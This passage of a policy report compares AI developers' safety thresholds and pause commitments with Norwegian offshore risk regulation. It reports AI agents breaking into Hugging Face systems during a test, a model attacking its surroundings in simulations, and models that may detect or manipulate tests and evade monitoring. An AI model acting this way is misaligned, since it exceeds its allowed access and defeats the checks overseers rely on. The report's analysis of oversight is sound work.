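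METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain conditions for halting development.

### What a threshold looks like

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets how likely a harm may be. Suppose ten people a year would try to use a model to make a biological weapon, the company's safeguards would stop 99 per cent of the attempts, and one in a hundred of the rest would cause mass deaths. The expected number of such attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. If the safeguards stopped only 90 per cent of attempts, it would be one in 100 years. Both cases fall on the same side of any capability threshold because the model's capability is the same. Under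 a risk threshold of one attack in 500 years, the company could release the model with the better safeguards but not with the worse ones.

The three companies mainly use capability thresholds, perhaps because, as in the example, a company can test what its model does but has little basis for estimating how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The others concern novel weapons of this kind, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic will consider the last one met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers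 at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Without this fixed baseline, as AI tools spread, a model that helped no more than its competitors could look harmless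 even if all of them were dangerous.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels. The tracked levels are lower and trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical, according to a summary of the changes, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The September 2025 edition set one critical level at the point where a model would add severe expected harm by helping people with limited resources make weapons such as biological ones. Expected harm depends on both the model and how many people would try to make such weapons, so this definition combines capability and risk.

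None of these definitions includes a probability, and the companies describe acceptable risk in words. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but requires only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind (2025) refers to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and its September 2025 edition had a section on risk acceptance criteria, the same term that Norwegian regulations use.

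Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a risk is small enough, so it matters who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate.

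### What public rules require

Governments first obtained a joint commitment from AI companies on risk thresholds in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Later rules gave regulators some powers over the companies' frameworks but still let the companies set the thresholds.

| Rule | Legal force | What it means for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
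| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Companies set and publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below them |
| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act | Companies define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding on large developers | Companies publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and must follow what they publish |
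| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding on large developers | Companies publish a safety framework, broadly as in California |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Companies agree to internal controls and outside auditing |

The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other measures, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached them. Home governments could contribute to the thresholds where appropriate. No authority could penalise a company for breaking its commitments.

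The European rules go furthest in making companies justify their risk limits. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must divide each main risk into tiers, usually by capability, and include at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. They must explain why they consider the risk at a tier acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not simply proceed if the risk is unacceptable. They must also give their framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question a weak justification but has no official figure to compare with the company's criteria. Norway does not require its offshore operators to justify their limits in this way.

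California's SB 53 requires developers to consider catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under this definition, although it would fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm". But the law sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. A company could comply with a high threshold as long as it published its approach and followed it. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, a small sum for the largest developers.

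The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have set this limit itself, though in words rather than as a number. The amended law follows California's approach instead.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which can show that a company has ignored its own policy or tested its models badly. This matters when so much depends on the company's account of itself. However, a duty to undergo an audit does not set an acceptable level of risk, and unless the state supplies a standard, auditors have to measure the company against its own. The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026, has the same limitation. According to the Associated Press's report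 of the signing, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which sets an acceptable level of risk.

Companies have also separated the documents they write for regulators from their main safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal uses. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for threats such as human extinction, rather than in the sense of SB 53. A promise that a company makes only in its voluntary policy may be harder for a regulator to enforce than one in its compliance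 document.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If the company then lacked the required safeguards, it would first look for interim ones. If it found none, it would withdraw the model, or delete it if it could not protect the model from theft. It would also pause the training of comparable or more capable models until its security was adequate.

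The pledge already had an exception. If a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI similarly reserved the right, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

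On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general pledge. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help make known biological weapons, for example, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous content. At its highest threshold, the automation of AI research, it promises security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and published risk reports. It treats the stricter industry recommendations as a goal and says it cannot commit to meeting them alone.

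Anthropic still commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

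Suppose Anthropic and a competitor both expect to automate AI research within two months, and the competitor has poor security. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitor cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic could proceed even if its own safety argument were weak. It would have to publish its reasoning, and if that reasoning relied heavily on competitors' behaviour, the risk report would need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The present policy no longer includes a promise to stop in such a race, when keeping that promise would hurt the company most.

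Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

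Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The ambiguity of the tests does not by itself justify removing the pause, since the old policy treated doubtful cases as if the model had crossed the threshold. The justification has to come from the argument about competitors. That argument is reasonable in that the total risk depends on every developer, but it also relies on an estimate of how much good Anthropic does by staying at the forefront, and the company has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

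The timing made the change more important, because Anthropic revised the consequences of crossing a threshold just as it was becoming less sure whether its models had crossed one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, but it noted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic presented the timing as an advantage, since it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

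The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and obtain an outside review if a report on its most capable models omits important information. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, emphasises that these are not hard commitments. People outside the company can therefore learn more about its risks than before, but they have fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

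Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. By December it had decided to delay the pretraining of new advanced models, the first stage of building them, by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it to, but it gives little indication of what Anthropic would do in a close race.

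### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI kept its stricter rule and then had to apply it. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the High level, the main requirement is to have safeguards in place before release.

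In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

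OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, and many Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It cited the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research, and wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

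OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August and four days later designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. It had also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

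In the same announcement, the company judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. It would at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. It also reported two improvements over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and Sol refused 59 per cent.
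- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.

The first result means Astra itself would still comply with about 85 of every 1,000 such requests, so protection against misuse also depends on the filters and monitoring around the model. The second is reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way when it is not being tested, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI conducted both tests itself.

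Whether OpenAI complied with its framework depends on how one reads it. The company never halted all development of Astra, but it paused some training for two weeks and then continued smaller runs under stricter controls. Its announcements did not invoke the framework's instruction to halt. A defender can say that the instruction applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards by the time it confirmed the Critical level. A critic can answer that OpenAI had been unable to rule out that level since 7 August and that some work on the model continued. The framework published in 2025 described the High safeguards standard in detail but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI therefore decided whether the model had crossed the threshold, what safeguards were enough and whether it had them.

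The threshold still had an effect. OpenAI delayed a commercially valuable model, restricted its most dangerous abilities and told the public about them before release. The Hugging Face incident would probably have caused some of the delay even without a threshold, and OpenAI does not separate the two causes in its account.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with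 the Safety Advisory Group, so this review does not appear to be automatic.

### Proposals for shared limits

Both companies now want others to help set or judge the limits. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development. Hours later, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level. Altman and Brockman argued that even a system that behaved as intended could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing, and that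 society should decide how far to go.

The proposal would also keep cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious ones, because all would face a common limit. OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic dropped its own pledge because of the same concern about losing ground.

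OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A perplexity limit is easier to state than a limit on a capability such as helping a novice make a weapon, but perplexity doesn't measure danger or the strength of a company's safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The company has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

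## How far the Norwegian experience applies to AI developers

AI developers, like Norwegian oil operators, decide for themselves how much risk of a very large accident they will accept. Writers on AI thresholds have looked mainly to nuclear power and aviation for guidance. They have not examined how Norway's offshore system has worked, so its lessons for AI developers are inferred from the offshore evidence.

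The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, has dealt with AI as something that oil companies use. Its *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* reports that Havtil sent the industry a memorandum in May 2025 confirming that its rules on risk and barrier management also apply to AI systems. The memorandum concerns companies that install AI on platforms, not developers that train the models.

### Who should set the thresholds

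Few specialists think that AI companies should set thresholds alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. In autumn 2024 the experts rated 98 statements, including five about who should set thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
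|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these had the lowest rating of all 98 statements. The experts worried most about bias. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44).

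They were neutral about governments setting outer bounds and companies setting their own thresholds within them, which is close to the British offshore arrangement. But they supported the main components of that arrangement: an upper threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), and a duty to add safeguards for risks between the two unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

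The survey has limits. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. No question covered whether thresholds are a good tool. Support for a panel is also weak evidence of how strict its threshold would be.

The main argument for having public authorities set the criteria is that society should decide how much risk to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and concludes that regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. In aviation, the American regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers state no such figure, but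 they set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders cannot easily see what it is.

Under the framework, until regulators act, developers should state their tolerance, consult the public and regulators, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies against similar criteria. One company's safety framework, OpenAI's judging by its description, got zero for how the company defined its tolerance. The assessors found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

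Two other works take a similar position. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises organisations to base their thresholds on widely recognised ideas of unacceptable risk as well as their own risk tolerance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an arrangement in which regulators set the thresholds and companies must show that their models stay within them.

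*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares regulation in four older industries: nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Government agencies in these industries define acceptable risk, companies have to show that they meet the definition, and inspectors check. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the estimated frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Behrens and Özcan chose industries with well-developed rules, so their comparison shows where regulation can end up but is less helpful on its early years. They note that such rules often came only after a disaster, as American dam safety guidelines did in 1978, two years after the Teton dam failed. Norway's offshore rules also followed a disaster, the loss of the *Alexander L. Kielland*.

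Participants in a public consultation held alongside the survey recommended a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung more often than any other publication. The paper distinguishes two uses of a risk threshold. A company can compare its estimate of a model's risk with the threshold to decide whether to release the model, or it can work out in advance which capabilities would make the risk too high and test for those. The second method also requires a risk estimate, but not a new one for every release.

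Some experts doubt that the older industries are a good guide at all. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop of AI companies, officials, and nuclear and aviation representatives. Some participants pointed out that AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

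### Harm that no company could pay for

Abrahamsen and Aven argued that operators will choose lax limits because part of the harm from an accident falls on others. This argument is stronger for AI. In the offshore example, the operator bore 10 billion kroner of a 40 billion loss, or a quarter. If an AI developer worth 1 trillion dollars caused a catastrophe that cost society 50 trillion, the developer would bear only a fiftieth of the loss, even if a court took everything it had.

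A safeguard that cost 1 billion dollars and reduced the probability of this catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 would be worth 25 billion to society but only half a billion to the developer. A developer that considered only its own losses would not buy the safeguard or set a threshold that required it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disputes the assumption that nobody can enforce voluntary commitments, and argues that developers of the most capable models should have broader duties of care. Wider liability would help with smaller disasters, but it cannot make a company pay more than it is worth.

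However, an oil company's directors are not on the platform when it explodes, whereas the people who run an AI company would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. They may therefore have a much stronger motive to prevent one than the company's finances alone would give them. Competition weakens this motive. If four developers each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total is about 3.9 per cent. A developer that stops reduces the total to about 3 per cent, but it bears the whole cost of stopping and remains exposed to the risk from the other three.

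Offshore operators don't have this problem to the same degree, since a lax neighbour does not usually make a careful operator's platform more dangerous. They also work under one regulator and cannot move their fields to another country. AI companies compete across borders, and Behrens and Özcan list cross-border harm as one of the two characteristics that should shape AI risk rules. Uncompensated harm is therefore a stronger reason for governments to set the limit for AI than for oil, but a limit set by one government would achieve less for AI.

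An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who resemble the neighbours of a chemical plant more than a platform's crew. Several European countries protect such neighbours with official risk limits, whereas Norwegian offshore operators set their own criteria for harm to third parties. These criteria are the part of the Norwegian system most relevant to AI, but they are among the least studied, and the offshore evidence does not show how strict they are.

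### Estimates that vary ten-thousandfold

Offshore analysts can draw on decades of records of leaks, fires and valve failures, and critics still doubt that they know enough for a numerical limit. AI developers know far less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes several gaps:

- Many safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.
- Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that attracted most attention and not the most serious or frequent ones.
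- Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and so underestimate it.
- Small differences in how testers word a task can change the result.

Ersdal proposed asking whether several teams of analysts would get the same answer. For AI catastrophes they almost certainly would not. The earlier example of biological weapons assumed ten attempts a year, safeguards that stop 99 per cent of them and a success rate of 1 in 100 for the rest, which gives one attack in 1,000 years. For the same model and safeguards, a more optimistic team might assume one attempt a year and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives one attack in 100,000 years. A more pessimistic team might assume 100 attempts a year and a success rate of 1 in 10, which gives one attack in ten years. The optimistic team would find that the model met a limit of one attack in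 1,000 years, and the pessimistic team would find that it did not.

The Norwegian reviewers thought that where knowledge is this weak, companies should add robustness, learn more and argue their case in words. The experts in the AI survey held similar views. They agreed that a developer whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before release (1.49), but were neutral on an automatic ban (0.00). Offshore regulators face the same lack of knowledge about AI in their own industry. In slides for a regulators' forum, Bergh (2025) noted that there were no clear criteria for reporting AI incidents and nobody had yet investigated one in the petroleum sector.

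AI developers have an advantage over offshore operators because they can base capability thresholds on direct tests. A developer can ask a model a thousand times to find flaws in a browser, but an operator cannot set off a blowout to see what would happen to its platform, so a fatal accident rate for major accidents cannot be tested this way. Capability tests, however, do not cover the step from capability to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might want to cause it. This makes it harder to say how strong the safeguards need to be.

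One response to an incomplete analysis is to make the limit stricter, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests for developers that have analysed fewer types of harm. For example, society might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from a model whose developer has analysed only biological weapons. If experts think biological weapons account for a quarter of the danger, the limit for that part should be 1 in 4,000, although the experts' estimate is another guess.

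Weak knowledge of a risk is a problem for any numerical limit, whether a company or a government sets it. But it also makes the interests of whoever sets the limit matter more, because an analyst who can defend any estimate between once in ten years and once in 100,000 years has much more room to favour the employer than one whose estimates can vary by a factor of two.

### When developers reach their own limits

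The finding that operators' limits seldom changed a design does not transfer well to AI developers. On the Norwegian shelf, risk fell further below the limits as platforms became safer. AI models become more capable every few months, which brings them closer to any fixed threshold. An oil operator could leave a lenient limit in place without taking any action, but a developer whose model reaches a threshold has to add safeguards, stop, or change the rule.

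Developers have now had to make this choice. OpenAI added safeguards to Astra and judged for itself that they were enough, while Anthropic changed its rule. Two companies over a few months do not establish a pattern, but these cases suggest that the main danger in AI is a company revising its limit, or the consequences of reaching it, when keeping to the limit would hurt the company most.

A developer can also set out in advance when it may revise its own criteria. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises clauses in Meta's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks on what the company may do if a competitor reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards. It argues that such clauses show safety decisions under self-regulation "may become reactive and strategic", and that governments should make those decisions instead.

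The least visible way to relax a limit is to move the baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models as the baseline. If each new model is 20 per cent more dangerous than the last, and the developer judges each increase too small to matter, the danger after five new models is about two and a half times the original, without the developer having broken a rule. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons prevents this drift.

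Companies sometimes have good reason to revise their risk limits. The Norwegian complaint was that operators had left theirs unchanged for more than 20 years, and a threshold that a company wrote in 2023 for AI models nobody had built yet is likely to need correction. Whether anyone outside the company has to agree to the change matters more. Norwegian operators can change their own limits but not the authorities' 1 in 10,000 criterion. AI developers have no equivalent limit beyond their control. California requires them to publish material changes, which lets outsiders object to a weaker limit but not prevent it.

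Making a company's own limit binding has a drawback in AI, as it does in Norway. If *Catastrophic Liability* is right that courts could enforce voluntary commitments, developers have a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

### What surrounds the limit in Norway

Norwegian operators set their limits within a system that has other protections. AI has only some of them.

| Support | Norwegian shelf | AI |
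|---|---|---|
| Minimums set by the authorities | The 1 in 10,000 criterion for main safety functions, and technical rules that no risk calculation can set aside | No official level of acceptable risk |
| State consent | Approval of development plans and consent to start operation | EU, Californian and New York law do not make release depend on a regulator's approval |
| Participation by the people at risk | Unions, employers and authorities develop the rules together | No equivalent standing arrangement |
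| Public risk series | A yearly survey of near-misses on the whole shelf, with results since 2001 | Individual companies' reports and incident databases |
| Legal duty to go below the limit | Further reduction unless the cost is significantly disproportionate | An EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, with no such cost test |

The lack of minimum requirements probably matters most. A country that only required AI developers to set thresholds would copy the part of the Norwegian system that seems to have had the least effect on design.

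Norway's function-based rules also rely on established engineering practice, because they refer to industry standards for the methods, as Heide explains in slides from the regulator. AI developers are beginning to agree on which dangers to address. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but says the methods for assessing autonomous behaviour are still evolving. Agreeing on the dangers falls well short of setting a standard for how strong a company's safeguards must be.

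State consent would be harder to time for an AI model than for a platform. A platform cannot blow out before it drills, so a regulator can wait until the design is finished. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out that an AI system could cause harm during training, for example if its developers lost control of it. Approval before public release would come too late to prevent that. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a scenario with an earlier check, in which a company notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. In this scenario, government examiners already work alongside the company and have known about the model for months. Norway's experience with the Goliat platform, where the regulator consented despite known faults, shows that such a check depends on the examiners' willingness to refuse.

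Unions would be difficult to replace in AI regulation because they represent people who know the platform and will be on it when something goes wrong. AI companies' employees know the systems but are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, while the public is at risk but mostly lacks the knowledge. Some survey participants raised this lack of knowledge as a problem with broad participation. However, participants in the OECD workshop noted that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgement, and a panel does not need to understand how a model is trained to say what chance of a disaster it would accept. It would need independent staff to tell it whether the company's risk estimate was credible.

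A public risk series for AI would first need common definitions. The Norwegian survey can count leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second because every operator can measure them. If two AI companies' agents each exceeded their permitted limits 200 times in a year, a company that monitored every session might find 180 cases, while one that monitored one session in a hundred might find two. A simple count would make the more careful company look 90 times worse. Companies would have to monitor to the same standard before anyone could compare them, and keep that standard unchanged for years before anyone could see a trend.

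### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

The people who train a model usually know more about it than anyone else. They can test it during training, when outsiders have nothing to test, and they know which safeguards are feasible. The survey's respondents wanted companies to have incentives to develop better safeguards (1.20). Schuett and colleagues note that the companies employ many safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions.

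Speed is perhaps the best argument for letting AI developers set their own risk criteria. Vinnem expected new offshore regulations to take several years. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research twice within about four months. If a regulator had written that definition into law, it might still have been consulting on the first change when Anthropic made the second.

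Regulators also lack the staff. The scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation depends on a national laboratory expanded for the purpose, with special powers over hiring and pay. Without such powers, a government would compete for specialists with some of the richest companies in the world.

Norway's authorities published their own criterion ten years before they required operators to set any, whereas AI companies published thresholds while governments had none. If governments discouraged developers from setting thresholds before offering something better, there could be no thresholds at all. A hasty official limit could also be based on the wrong measure. Some laws use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate, but the experts agreed that this measure should not be used on its own to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

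These are good reasons for developers to propose thresholds and run the tests, but weaker reasons for giving them the final say. The experts surveyed rejected a compromise in which companies would set thresholds for now and governments would set them later, almost as firmly as they rejected leaving thresholds to companies permanently. The offshore record also casts doubt on the argument from expertise, since nearly all Norwegian operators chose the same average limit and kept it.

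Britain's experience suggests that a regulator can build capacity when it has to. HSE had assessed 225 offshore safety cases within about five years of the Piper Alpha inquiry's report. But HSE could draw on an established engineering profession, and AI changes a lot in five years.

### Four reforms, applied to AI

The Norwegian debate has produced four main alternatives to the present rule, and each has a version for AI.

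The smallest change would be to make developers justify their thresholds to a regulator that can reject them. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for the justification, and Norwegian reviewers have recommended something similar for operators. To do this well, the regulator would need staff who can judge the arguments and access to the tests behind them. It would also help to see every company's case. In the American scenario, teams that specialise in one kind of risk test all the developers, so they can ask why one company thinks a safeguard necessary and another does not. The main weakness is that an official can fault a company's reasoning but will struggle to refuse its conclusion if the state has never defined acceptable risk. Comparing companies will not reveal leniency that they all share.

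A regulator could instead set the outer limit, as HSE does in Britain. This deals most directly with uncompensated harm. The limit could be a probability or a forbidden capability (a "red line" in writing on AI). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer keeps the yearly chance of causing 500 million dollars of damage below 1 per cent. If ten developers did that independently, the chance that at least one of them caused such damage in a given year could be almost 10 per cent. A regulator that set a probability would therefore have to limit the total risk, divide it among the developers, and decide what happens when an eleventh arrives.

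Risk estimates can differ so much that nobody could yet check compliance with such a limit. A red line is easier to test, and the experts in the survey agreed that developers should pause development and deployment if they cross one (1.27). But a red line ignores safeguards by definition, so it would treat a well-guarded model in a secure laboratory the same as one that anyone can download. Under either kind of limit, regulators in several countries would have to adopt much the same one to keep developers from moving abroad or losing ground to foreign rivals, and they might agree on one so loose that it ruled out almost nothing.

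Mandatory safeguards without a limit on risk would resemble the rules that seem to have done most for safety on Norwegian platforms. A law could require developers to protect models against theft, block help with known biological weapons, keep records of what their AI agents do and be able to shut them down. Inspectors could check all of this without estimating probabilities. Lawmakers would need evidence of which safeguards work, and the experts agreed that it is still unclear what would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13).

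Offshore rules are also a weaker precedent for requiring specific AI safeguards than they seem. An offshore fire wall has to pass a standard test, and fires do not adapt to get past it. People who want to misuse a model will look for ways around its filters, and a capable AI system might try to evade its monitoring. A list of required safeguards could therefore become outdated quickly, while companies that followed it could still say they had done what the state asked.

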